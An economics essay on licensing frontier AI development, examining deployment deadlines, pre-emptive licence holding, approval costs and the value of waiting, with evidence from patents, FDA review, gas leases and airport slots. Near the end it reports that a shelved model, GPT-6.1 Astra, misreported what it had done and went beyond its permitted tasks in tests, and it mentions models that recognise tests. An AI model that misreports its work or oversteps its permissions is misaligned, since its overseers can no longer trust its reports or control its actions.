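Whether the government should want this depends on why it set the limit at five. If it had too few inspectors to supervise a sixth company, replacing an idle holder with an active one makes good use of the five licences. But if it thought every additional frontier developer increased the danger, an idle licence would reduce risk as well as competition. The deadline would then promote competition by raising the risk back to the highest level the government had decided to tolerate.

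The definition of use would also need care. A company that spends three years training a model and studying its dangers isn't warehousing its licence in any ordinary sense, even if it has released nothing. If the number of development licences were limited, requiring holders to start and continue serious work would fit the purpose better than requiring them to release a model. If holders could sell their licences, the licences would probably become very valuable, and a company close to its deadline could sell, as EchoStar did. If they could not sell, as under New York's bill, an unused licence would return to the government, which could choose the next holder or run an auction.

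Licences could also come with a share of rationed computing power or electricity, and the test would then have different results for the licence and the resource. Suppose a government reserves 2,000 megawatts for frontier AI and gives each of four developers 500. If one developer uses only 200, a competitor could use the idle 300. Reassigning that electricity would help the competitor, but ending the first developer's permission to build models would not.

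A deployment deadline would therefore track model releases when it should track electricity use. A developer allotted 500 megawatts could meet the deadline by releasing a small model while using only 200. Another might use all 500 for training and safety tests and lose its licence because it had not released anything. A rule modelled on airport slots would work better, for example by requiring each developer to use 80% of its share over a year or return the unused part. The first developer could then continue with 200 megawatts, and the other 300 would go to somebody else. This condition makes sense only if the government does the rationing, because an idle licence doesn't reserve chips or electricity that developers buy on the open market.

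During a halt on new licences, a strict deadline would reduce competition, much as a permanent cap on Amazon's constellation would have done. The case for a deadline looks strongest here at first, because existing holders are protected from newcomers and one that does nothing seems to be wasting a rare privilege. But the halt itself keeps newcomers out. If one of three holders lost its licence, two would remain and the excluded companies would be no better off, so the case for a deadline fails on the test's second question.

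If a government has stopped issuing new licences, a deployment deadline can open the industry to newcomers only if the government reissues lapsed licences or lets holders sell theirs. Reissuing turns the halt into a fixed number of licences. Allowing sales may also let newcomers in, since a company that expects to lose its licence has a reason to offer it to an outsider before it lapses. If the government stopped issuing licences because it considered frontier AI too dangerous, the deadline would also press the remaining developers to release their models by a fixed date.

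## Entry deterrence by idle licences and by costly approval

Critics often call licensing a barrier to entry, which can refer to two different problems. An established company may hold a licence it doesn't use so that a rival can't have it, which economists call pre-emption. Approval may also take so much money and time that only established companies can get through it, even if anyone is free to apply. A deployment deadline doesn't make approval faster or less expensive, and it prevents pre-emption only under conditions that frontier AI may not meet.

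### Paying to keep a licence idle

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out the standard argument about pre-emption in a 1982 article on patents. They compared how much a new technology is worth to a monopolist and to a company that wants to enter the monopolist's market. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, describes their model as a bidding game in which each company makes one bid for the patent. The monopolist has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain, so it bids more and remains a monopolist. It may not want to use the technology. According to Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017), the monopolist will buy a patent and shelve it if the patent costs less than the profit the monopolist gains by keeping competitors out.

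The same argument applies to licences. Suppose a government will issue only two licences for frontier AI, and an incumbent already uses one and earns 100. If a rival gets the second licence and enters the market, the incumbent's profit falls to 35 and the rival earns 30. The rival will therefore pay up to 30 for the licence. The incumbent will pay up to 65, the profit it would otherwise lose, and leave the licence idle. In an auction, the incumbent would win with a bid just above 30.

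The incumbent wins because competition reduces the companies' total profit. Let M be the incumbent's profit without a rival, D its profit after the rival enters, and E the rival's profit. The incumbent will outbid the rival if

M − D > E

In the example, the left side is 65 and the right side is 30. The condition usually holds when two companies would sell similar products, because competition forces prices down. It can fail if the rival would sell a very different one. A rival that expected to earn 70, perhaps from customers the incumbent can't serve, would win the auction and use the licence.

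An auction therefore doesn't guarantee that a licence goes to the company that would make the best use of it. Giving licences away may be worse. If a licence costs only an application fee, the incumbent can keep the rival out for much less than 30 by applying first. A regulator that chooses between applicants on merit could turn the incumbent down, but the incumbent would still have a reason to spend up to 65 on lawyers, lobbyists and a better application.

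### When pre-emption fails

An idle licence is worth nothing to an incumbent if every qualified developer can get one, so pre-emption works only when licences are limited. Even then, it becomes more expensive as the number of spare licences grows. If each spare licence costs 30, buying two would cost 60 and protect 65 of profit, but buying three would cost 90.

Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, showed that the usual argument for a lasting monopoly does not hold when new production capacity becomes available in stages, because keeping a rival out at one stage affects the cost of doing so later. The incumbent may not try to deter entry until the final stage. A government that released licences one at a time could therefore make pre-emption harder than one that sold them all at once.

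Frontier AI has several incumbents, whereas Gilbert and Newbery considered one. Suppose that three companies would each lose 25 if a fourth entered, and that the newcomer would earn 30. Together the three would lose 75, far more than the newcomer would earn. But each would lose less than 30 on its own, so each would rather let another pay for the idle licence. Vickers shows that this free-rider problem can end the incumbents' dominance. He also shows that incumbents can solve it by buying the patent through a joint venture, which is in their interest unless the patent greatly reduces costs. Three AI companies that jointly bought a licence and left it unused would probably face an antitrust case.

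The best-known objection to the theory is that research may fail, whereas in Gilbert and Newbery's model the company that spends the most is certain to get the patent. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) models research as uncertain and finds the opposite, that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so is less likely to get the patent. The usual explanation is that the incumbent already profits from the old technology. Finding a new one sooner would partly replace that profit, while the challenger has no such profit to lose.

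Gilbert and Newbery replied that the different results came from assumptions about which company moves first, not from uncertainty. Vickers reviewed the debate and concluded that no assumption about the order of moves is entirely satisfactory when companies must choose their research spending once and for all.

Reinganum's objection is much stronger for AI research than for AI licences. A developer can spend billions of dollars on a model and still lose to a competitor with a better idea, so an incumbent can't reliably make every breakthrough first by outspending its rivals. But in a licence auction, the highest bidder gets the licence. If a government did limit the number of licences, pre-emption would be easier than it is with patents.

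Salant (1982), another early critic, pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the argument relies on the assumption that nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If sales are possible, a newcomer that is better at research will win the patent race, and one of the two companies will then buy the other's patent. Pre-emption never happens, but the market still ends up with one producer. In the licence example, suppose the rival wins the second licence. The licence is worth 30 to the rival and 65 to the incumbent, so both gain if the incumbent buys it for 45.

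A ban on transfers, like the one in New York's bill, would prevent that sale. But the original allocation would then matter more to the incumbent, because the incumbent couldn't buy the licence later. The ban might not stop the incumbent from buying the rival company, so the government would also need to police mergers.

### How much a use condition must cost

Now suppose the government requires each holder to use its licence. Let C be the incumbent's cost of complying, net of any extra revenue. The second licence is now worth 65 − C to the incumbent and still 30 to the rival, so the incumbent will outbid the rival unless C is greater than 35. If C is 10, for example, the incumbent can bid up to 55, win the licence, and accept the compliance cost to keep the rival out.

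This makes the condition much weaker for AI than for mobile spectrum. A spectrum holder has to build an expensive network, while a frontier developer might only have to release a modified version of a model it already sells. The law could require a new model that performs as well as the best on the market, but officials would then have to judge whether each release was good enough.

Even when a deployment condition is too expensive to meet, an incumbent can still use the licence to keep a rival out for a shorter period. Suppose that the licence and the profits last for ten years, that the profits arrive evenly, and that a holder has two years to deploy. An incumbent that doesn't intend to comply can hold the licence until it lapses, which protects two years of profit, worth 13. If the rival expects to receive the lapsed licence free of charge, entering two years earlier is worth only 6 to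 it, so the incumbent still wins the auction. The deadline reduces the exclusion from ten years to two, but only if the incumbent can't buy the same licence again when the government reissues it.

A simpler rule would limit each company, including its subsidiaries and partners, to one licence, so the incumbent couldn't bid for the second. Spectrum regulators have used similar limits for years, and officials could enforce this one without deciding what counts as a genuine deployment.

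However, a one-licence limit would not stop the incumbent from paying the second licence holder to stay out of the market, as Hoechst paid Andrx to hold back its generic heart drug. The holder would earn 30 by competing, so a payment of 40 would suit both companies. A deployment deadline could help, because a holder that did nothing would lose its licence and a different company could take its place. This is the best case for using a deadline against pre-emption, but it still requires a fixed number of licences and a definition of deployment that excludes a token release.

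### Raising rivals' costs

Expensive approval can protect an incumbent that is using its licence. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this general tactic "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. A company can gain from a rule that increases its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose that licences are unlimited but each company must pay for an approval process. Without the process, the rival enters and the incumbent earns 35.

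| Cost of approval for each company | Does the rival enter? | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 35 |
| 10 | Yes | 25 |
| 32 | No | 68 |
| 70 | No | 30 |

An approval process that costs each company 10 leaves both worse off. If it costs 32, the rival stays out because it would lose 2 by entering, and the incumbent almost doubles its profit even after paying the 32. At a cost of 70, the incumbent pays more than it gains from having no competitor. Any cost between 30 and 65 makes the incumbent better off than it was without approval, so a company may oppose a cheap rule and support an expensive one. If the law exempted models already on the market, the incumbent might pay nothing and keep the whole 100.

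Delay has a similar effect. Suppose a start-up has raised $600 million, spends $50 million a month and finishes its first model after nine months. It then has enough money for three more months. A six-month review would bankrupt the company unless it could raise more, even if the regulator charged nothing and eventually approved the model. An established developer can wait because customers are still paying for its previous model.

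### Regulation with and without capture

Established companies sometimes ask for costly rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit and use it to keep out competitors. This is the theory of regulatory capture. Stigler advised researchers to infer a policy's purpose from its effects rather than from what its supporters said.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) quotes a typical example from the economist W. Kip Viscusi. Large American textile companies stopped asking for changes to a workplace limit on cotton dust once they had paid for the equipment needed to meet it. The same expense now discouraged newcomers, so the companies had a reason to keep the rule even if they had not originally wanted it.

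Carpenter accepts that regulation often favours large companies but rejects Stigler's inference. He asks what would happen if every company had the same political influence and made products of the same quality. In his model, a regulator has to decide when to stop reviewing a drug and approve it. The harm observed during the trials is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where t is time, μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random variation and σ measures the size of that variation. The regulator can't observe μ directly. It wants to avoid damaging its reputation by approving a dangerous drug, and it can't easily reverse an approval, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence. It approves the drug only when the benefit of doing so exceeds both the expected damage from the drug's danger and the value of waiting.

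Large companies still do better in this model. They submit more products, so the regulator knows more about them and needs less time to decide. This advantage remains even if a company's safety record is worse than average. Larger companies also tend to enter new markets earlier, when organised patients are pressing for a treatment. A delay that might ruin a start-up does little harm to a company with many other products.

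Carpenter's argument means that a market full of large, licensed companies isn't enough to prove that those companies captured the regulator. But a newcomer faces the same disadvantage whether officials are corrupt or honest, and replacing them wouldn't remove it if it came from the review process itself.

### First entrants in drug and device review

Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, studied 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and that the agency later approved. Drugs that were later in the order of entry into their market took longer to be approved. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order was associated with a 3.6-month increase in expected approval time.

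Differences between diseases explained much more of this pattern than differences between companies. If companies had captured the FDA, the company's identity should have mattered more. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues conclude that officials were probably responding to patients, who have more reason to demand the first treatment for a disease than the fifth.

Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, compared 693 drugs with 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and silicone breast implants, that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. The devices fell into 249 of the narrow categories that the FDA defines by design and function. The first device in a category spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in review than the second. Stern estimates that tying up capital for that long costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new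 device to market.

Stern found little evidence that the first device in a category takes longer to approve because officials need time to understand a new technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some later designs in new categories. It already understood how defibrillators worked, but the first device in each new category still took longer to approve. Once Stern accounted for the new category, whether the technology was also new did not help explain approval times.

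Uncertainty about what an application should contain seems to matter more. Drug companies follow a fairly standard series of trials, but devices vary so much that the FDA often hasn't specified the evidence it wants when a company applies. Stern examined nine devices for which the agency later published formal guidelines. One was the drug-coated stent, a small tube that keeps an artery open. By the time the FDA published its criteria in 2008, companies had submitted five of these stents and it had approved four. Across the nine devices, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the guidelines appeared. The drop is large, though the estimate is rough because it rests on only nine devices.

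The delay also appears to affect who enters first. Among makers of heart and circulatory devices, the share of companies with limited finances was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016), the published version of Stern's study, also reports that small companies are less likely to enter first. This fits her explanation, although small companies might avoid new markets for other reasons, such as the cost of educating doctors.

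Both studies include only products that the FDA eventually approved, so they omit companies that never applied because of the cost. Their figures may therefore understate how many companies the approval process keeps out.

Frontier AI looks more like the device market. Regulators have no settled list of requirements, and each new model may raise questions that the previous one did not. Today's leaders would probably apply first, so they would bear the burden of teaching the regulator what to require, and later applicants could benefit from the precedents. Approval could then narrow the leaders' lead. But the leaders would also submit the most models and gain the advantage of familiarity that Carpenter describes. A small company with an unusual design would be worst off, because the regulator would not know it and it would have no precedent to follow.

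### When the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, comes closer to measuring the companies that approval keeps out. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and has sometimes moved an established type of device to a lower class, where approval is easier. Manufacturers find these decisions hard to predict. Rogers compared the devices that moved with similar ones that didn't.

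Class III medical devices need clinical trials and a full approval process that costs an average of $75 million. For Class II devices, companies usually have to show that their product is similar to one already on the market, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. When the FDA moved a device type from Class III to Class II, entry rose tenfold among companies with no previously approved device and fourfold among companies that already had approval for another type of device. Patent filings increased by 200% relative to the comparison groups.

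Rogers also studied devices that moved from Class II to Class I, where a manufacturer only has to register. Entry by new companies rose by 200%, but entry by established ones didn't change. The prices of procedures using these devices fell by 25%, and innovation increased most among small and inexperienced companies. This is good evidence that approval costs keep newcomers out of a market and affect them more than they affect established companies.

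The findings on safety are less useful for AI. Rogers found no significant increase in serious injuries or deaths, and fewer harmful incidents after devices moved to Class I. He suggests that companies took more care because they had lost the legal protection that FDA approval gave them. But these were familiar devices of low or moderate risk, and a lawsuit can't compensate for a catastrophe. Safety also improved most among larger companies, since small ones could go bankrupt if damages exceeded their assets and so had less reason to worry about lawsuits.

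### The dispute over AI licences

In May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI development above a certain level of capability. OpenAI was then the market leader, so the suggestion fitted Stigler's theory closely.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, objected that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They described lobbying for licensing as a form of regulatory capture. These few companies would gain more influence over public debate and could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Thousands of applications might also rely on the same model and share its security flaws. If many employers used it to screen job applications, they could all reject the same candidate because of the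 same error.

They also thought that governments couldn't enforce licensing for long. Falcon, one of the best open models at the time, was trained on 384 graphics processors for two months, which they estimated would cost less than $1 million. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen by a factor of 44. As training became cheaper, they expected that too many people would be able to train a dangerous model for governments to watch them all.

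The two objections are in tension, because licensed companies won't have a secure monopoly if almost anybody can build a powerful model without a licence. Both can still be right if the law deters honest start-ups but has little effect on people who are willing to break it, which would be bad for both safety and competition. This outcome is most likely when training is cheap, and least likely when it still requires a huge data centre that officials can easily find.

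Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected the frontier to become concentrated even without licensing. Training a model is expensive but serving one more customer costs very little, so a company's average cost falls as it grows. The leading companies also have better access to data, computing power and skilled staff. They concluded that the market tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition among less advanced models.

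Vipra and Korinek recommended keeping the frontier contestable, so that new companies can realistically challenge the leaders. They wanted competition authorities to watch for pricing meant to drive out rivals, and for lobbying to obtain rules that favour incumbents. They also wanted regulators to set standards for safety and reliability. Although market concentration makes regulatory capture more likely, they thought it also makes regulation more necessary, because customers with few alternatives can't easily punish a poor product.

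No single producer has emerged. In 2026, several American and Chinese developers compete at or near the frontier. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but they are far more capable than Falcon was. This competition reduces the value of an idle licence. Suppose it has already cut the incumbent's profit from 100 to 60, and a new entrant would cut it further to 35 while earning 30 itself. The incumbent would then pay at most 25 to keep the entrant out, while the entrant would bid up to 30 and win the auction.

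Supporters of licensing can reply to Kapoor and Narayanan that the cost of approval makes little difference because training costs already exclude most companies. But approval still matters to the few that could only just afford to enter. Suppose certifying a frontier model cost $75 million, as much as approval for an average high-risk device. This would add 7.5% to the costs of a company spending $1 billion on training, and 50% to those of a company that could train a competitive model for $150 million.

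The other common reply is that a threshold can exempt small companies. With the $1 billion threshold in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 act, a $75 million approval process would add at most 7.5% to a covered developer's training costs. This is a good answer to the fear that licensing would crush start-ups, and it undermines the claim that every licensing proposal protects incumbents from all competition.

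An exemption can also discourage small companies from growing. Suppose a developer would earn 10 below the threshold and 30 above it, but approval costs 25. It would net only 5 by crossing, so it would stay below and leave the frontier to the incumbents. Increasing the requirements gradually would reduce this effect. Lowering the threshold to cover cheap but dangerous models would impose approval costs on small developers again.

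Some people who worry about AI safety might welcome fewer competitors. Vipra and Korinek note that competition can push companies to release models sooner and spend less on safety research, while a dominant company has more reason to consider the damage its products could do. But they warn that an economy relying on one model is vulnerable to that model's failures. A government that wants fewer frontier developers should openly choose how many to allow, because high approval costs favour companies with money and experience with regulators, which are poor indicators of safety.

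### What a deployment deadline does for newcomers

A deployment deadline has no effect when approval is too expensive for a rival to seek. In the example with an approval cost of 32, the rival never applies, and the incumbent uses its licence and easily meets any deadline. No licence can lapse, so the incumbent keeps its protected profit.

Under a company licence, the deadline can even make entry harder, because only the newcomer still has to build a model, pass a review and find customers. Suppose approval costs 20 and the newcomer would earn 30 after entering, even if it entered late. Without a deadline, it expects a profit of 10. With a deadline that it has a one-in-three chance of missing, its expected earnings fall to 20, which only covers the cost of approval. If the risk of missing the deadline were any higher, the newcomer would expect to lose money by entering.

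Investors would probably notice this risk before the company did anything wrong, and they might demand better terms from a developer that could lose its licence because of a failed training run or a chip shortage. An incumbent with steady revenue could finance the same delay itself. A rule meant to stop established companies from holding unused licences would then raise their rivals' costs.

Counting the deployment deadline from certification would remove most of this danger, but the newcomer would still have to pay for the approval process. Stern's results suggest that publishing clear criteria before the first company applies would reduce that burden most. Lower fees for small developers and access to public testing facilities would also help, though neither would shorten a review. These measures would work whether licences were scarce or unlimited, and they wouldn't penalise a developer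 for taking longer to finish its model.

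## What a deployment deadline does to timing and care

A developer may also have a good reason not to release a finished model yet. It might want to investigate a strange test result, or wait to see whether a competitor's similar model causes trouble. A deployment deadline makes this caution harder, and sometimes impossible.

### The value of waiting

*Investment under Uncertainty*, by Dixit and Pindyck, explains why it is often a mistake to invest just because the expected benefits exceed the costs. Most investments are hard to reverse, and a company rarely knows how they will turn out. If it invests today, it gives up the chance to learn more before deciding. That chance is valuable, so the expected benefits should exceed the costs by enough to make up for losing it.

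The difference can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), the economists Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel found that, under quite ordinary assumptions, a company might do best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. In a simple version of the theory, a project costs I and its value V rises and falls at random. The company should invest once

V / I ≥ β / (β − 1), where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

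Here r is the interest rate and σ measures how much the project's value varies. In this version, r is also the share of that value that the company loses by waiting a year. With r = 4% and σ = 20%, β is 2, so the company should wait until V is twice I. If σ is 40%, it should wait until V is about 3.7 times I, because greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable.

If the right to invest expires on a fixed date, the company has less time to learn more as the date approaches. On the last day it has none, so it will invest if V is even slightly greater than I. A deadline can therefore make a company go ahead with a project it would otherwise have postponed, even though the project is no better than before.

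The theory fits the release of a model's weights well, because the developer can't take them back. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but can't undo a cyberattack that someone has already carried out using the model.

### When the developer bears only part of the harm

Suppose a finished model would produce a benefit of 100 if sound, but has a 20% chance of a flaw that would make it cause 400 in harm instead. The developer would bear a quarter of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. It can release the model now, or lose 10 by waiting and find out whether the flaw exists.

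| | Developer's expected value | Society's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0 |
| Wait, then release only a sound model | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 |
| Give up the licence | 0 | 0 |

Without a deadline, the developer waits, which is also best for society. If waiting means losing the licence, the developer gets 60 from releasing the model and nothing from waiting, so it releases it. Society's expected value falls from 70 to 0.

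Competition can produce the same outcome without a deadline. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, the developer might lose 25 by waiting. That would reduce the value of waiting to 55, so the developer would release its model immediately whatever its licence required. A deadline would then neither do further damage nor achieve anything.

More generally, let p be the chance of a flaw, H the harm, s the developer's share of the harm and c the cost of waiting. The developer waits if

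c < p × s × H

In the example, the right side is 20, but for society waiting is worthwhile as long as it costs less than p × H, which is 80. If waiting costs between 20 and 80, the developer releases the model too early even without a deadline. A deadline changes the decision only if waiting costs less than 20, when the developer would otherwise have correctly waited.

The deadline can also give a developer reason to release a model that it thinks is probably flawed. If the developer in the example would otherwise forfeit its licence, it gains on average from releasing any model with less than a 50% chance of a flaw, although society loses on average once the chance exceeds 20%. If the licence also covers future models worth 50 to the developer, it will release a model with up to a 75% chance of a flaw. A company with nothing else to release can therefore face more pressure under a company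 licence than under a model licence, because it would lose more by forfeiting.

These results depend on several assumptions, including how reliably waiting reveals the flaw. If it does so only half the time, the developer avoids 10 in expected harm but loses 10 by waiting, while society still gains 30. Better tests therefore help a regulator and also give the developer more reason to wait voluntarily.

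If a deadline forces the developer to release a model, certifying it first would limit the damage. With a free and immediate review that catches half of all flawed models, society's expected value is 40. If the review catches 90%, the expected value is 72, slightly more than when the developer waits. A deployment deadline is therefore much safer alongside a reliable review, but the evidence on models that recognise tests gives little reason to expect such a high detection rate.

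The ability to reverse a release matters just as much. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can limit the harm to 40 by shutting it down, releasing it now is worth 72 to society and waiting is worth 70. A deadline would do no harm in this case, but the same deadline could be disastrous for a model with open weights.

A long deadline might never affect the developer's decision. If the tests take three months and the deadline is a year away, the developer can finish them and still comply, and may even start them sooner. The deadline becomes a problem when the remaining work takes longer than the remaining time, which is most likely when a late test finds something unexpected.

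A legislature could allow extensions when a model has a safety problem. But almost every frontier model has some known fault, so a developer that just wanted to wait could usually cite one. The regulator would have to judge whether each fault was serious enough to justify a delay. If it granted most requests, the deadline would have little effect. If it refused most of them, developers would have less reason to look for faults near the deadline, since finding one could make them more liable for any harm it caused without getting them more time.

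### Drilling to keep a lease

The best evidence on how companies respond to this kind of deadline comes from oil and gas. An American company that wants to drill on somebody's land usually leases the mineral rights. It pays a sum at signing and later a royalty, a share of its revenue. The lease requires it to drill within a fixed period, typically three to ten years, or lose its rights.

In *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024) studied 38,694 leases in the Haynesville Shale, a gas field in Louisiana. About 92% gave the company three years to drill, and 78% allowed it to buy an extension, usually of two years. Louisiana combines leases into units of about a square mile, and a single well keeps every current lease in the unit in force for as long as the well produces gas.

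Companies did much of their drilling in the last few months before the first lease in a unit expired. Drilling peaked again two years later, when lease extensions ran out. Of the 1,226 units in the study, companies drilled in 712, and 74% of those had only one well. Gas prices and leasing both peaked in early 2008, but drilling peaked about two years later, shortly before many leases were due to expire.

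Some of these wells were bad investments on their own. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimated profits for the first well in each of 73 units. When no lease was about to expire, profits averaged $1.18 million per well. When leases on more than 10% of the unit's land were about to expire, profits averaged $0.24 million and 37% of the wells lost money. The companies probably drilled the unprofitable wells to keep the right to drill more later. A frontier developer could similarly release a model at a loss to keep a licence that covered its future models.

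The wells drilled just before expiry were complete and produced gas, and their output, water use and reported cost were not noticeably low, so the study doesn't show that companies worked carelessly when they were short of time. But a company could keep its lease by starting to drill before the deadline, then take the time it needed to finish the well. An AI developer with a deadline for releasing a model must finish its safety work by then. A deadline for submitting the model to review would be closer to the drilling rule.

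Deadlines caused unprofitable drilling, but Herrnstadt and colleagues found a reason to keep them. A royalty takes a share of revenue regardless of costs, so it makes some worthwhile wells unprofitable for the company and delays others. A deadline gets the delayed wells drilled sooner. The researchers modelled companies' decisions to estimate a unit's average combined value to the company and the landowner.

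| | No deadline | Five-year deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No royalty | $5.63 million | $5.49 million |
| 25% royalty | $4.66 million | $4.73 million |

Without a royalty, the deadline reduces total value because companies drill too soon. With a royalty, it recovers about 7% of the value that the royalty destroys. That share rises to 43% if each unit has room for only one well and the amount of water used doesn't affect the well's output, as in older kinds of gas field. The deadline works less well in shale because it affects only the first well and doesn't restore the spending on water that the royalty discourages.

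Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis made weaker claims for deadlines as their work developed. *The Economics of Time-Limited Development Options*, their 2020 working paper, concluded that a deadline could increase both the landowner's expected revenue and the total value. In the main model of the 2024 article, a deadline still produces a small gain in total value, but the landowner's revenue falls slightly.

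A deadline is therefore useful if something else makes companies wait too long. AI developers don't pay a royalty on each model they release, but they also don't collect all of the benefit. A hospital, for example, might gain far more from a model than it pays, and a developer that ignores this gain has too little reason to release the model soon. The developer also ignores much of the harm, which makes it release too early. Without evidence that the uncollected benefit is the larger problem, the drilling study gives little support to a deadline for AI.

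### Flights to keep a slot

Airlines have also used rights they didn't need in order to keep them. In the winter of 2006–07, British Mediterranean Airways flew a plane without passengers between Heathrow and Cardiff to keep a slot at Heathrow.

The best-known dispute came in December 2021, during the pandemic, when Lufthansa chief executive Carsten Spohr said that his group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots, even though the European Union had temporarily lowered the required use to 50%. The European Commission replied that its rules didn't require airlines to fly empty aircraft and that airlines could ask for exemptions. Ryanair's chief executive suggested that Lufthansa sell the seats cheaply. Spohr's figure is weak evidence of how many flights were nearly empty, because Lufthansa wanted a looser rule and an unnecessary flight isn't always an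 empty one.

An airline can meet the slot rule with an empty aircraft because the rule counts flights, not passengers. Regulators could count passengers instead, but they would then have to decide how many make a flight worthwhile. They would face a similar difficulty if an AI developer released a model that hardly anybody wanted.

### Models that developers held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

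Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was also less likely to become "lazy" when a task was difficult. This persistence may have been hard to separate from its tendency to carry on without permission. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a useful improvement against a safety problem, and a deadline would have given it another reason to favour release.

Waiting put OpenAI at a visible commercial disadvantage. Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. In the worked example's terms, OpenAI must have thought the harm it would bear from a bad release exceeded the cost of waiting. Legal pressure may have contributed. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable's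 *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If such pressure raised the developer's share of the harm in the example from a quarter to a half, the developer would wait whenever waiting cost less than 40.

The effect of a deployment deadline on OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra would have depended on what the licence covered. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before. If the licence covered the whole company, OpenAI would already have met the deadline and could have shelved GPT-6.1 without penalty. If it covered only GPT-6.1, OpenAI would eventually have had to release the model or lose permission to do so.

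Even the second licence might have let OpenAI avoid the deadline. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and train it further for use in later GPT-6 models. If the deadline ran from the end of training, OpenAI could have argued that the period had not begun because training was not finished.

Meta waited longer, with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg writing on 15 September that it had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) describes Muse as a personal AI agent, while ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it a model. Under a licence for Muse itself, the delay would have mattered only if the deadline fell within those months.

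Zuckerberg gave two reasons why developers would be careful without a coordinated slowdown. Users won't want an agent that doesn't do what they ask, and a company faces serious liability if its model causes harm. His account is self-serving, since he was arguing that Meta didn't need others to slow down first. But in both cases the developer bears more of the losses from a flaw, which is when it will wait to deploy.

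The Muse delay shows why the length of a deadline would be hard to choose. Two years would give a developer plenty of time for safety work, but several newer models might overtake its model before it had to release anything. Six months would get models to the public while they were still among the best, but could have made Meta stop its safety work early. A legislature that wants to speed up frontier releases would probably have to choose a deadline close to the delay that careful developers already need.

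Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, planned no early releases. Its founders said they would pursue one product, a safe superintelligence, and would not compete over regular product updates. The Chinese news article *Ilya新模型要来了？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the company published no research in the two years after its founding.

That plan may have changed. In August 2026, Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said the company was about to launch its first model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. Some observers claimed that people close to Sutskever were already testing it, but nobody confirmed this. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described SSI by its original aim and mentioned no launch, so the company had probably not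 released a model by then.

If SSI had received a company licence with a two-year deployment deadline when it was founded, the licence would have lapsed in June 2026. The lapse would have helped other developers only if the number of licences was limited. SSI could have avoided the lapse by releasing a minor model, but that would have taken staff and computing power away from the research that investors were paying for.

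Other new laboratories could have the same problem. Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 research-focused AI companies founded over a two-year period, fewer than 35% of which had released commercial products. Some were only months old, and many would not need a frontier licence. But a deadline suited to companies that sell new models every few months would be a poor fit for companies doing longer research.

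Investors can already limit how long a company does research without a product. Globes reports that some of SSI's backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards one. Investors can change their minds if the company explains what it has found, whereas a statutory deadline would apply even if everyone who had seen the model thought its deployment should wait.

### What would count as deployment

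The law could define deployment as using the model at all, giving outsiders access to it, or making it available to the general public. In the table, the licence is assumed to cover one particular model, and the definition based on outsiders' access is assumed to exempt access given mainly for safety testing.

| What the developer does | Any use counts | Outside access counts | Only general availability counts |
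|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model in its own research | Complies | Does not comply | Does not comply |
| Lets outside experts test its safety | Complies | Does not comply | Does not comply |
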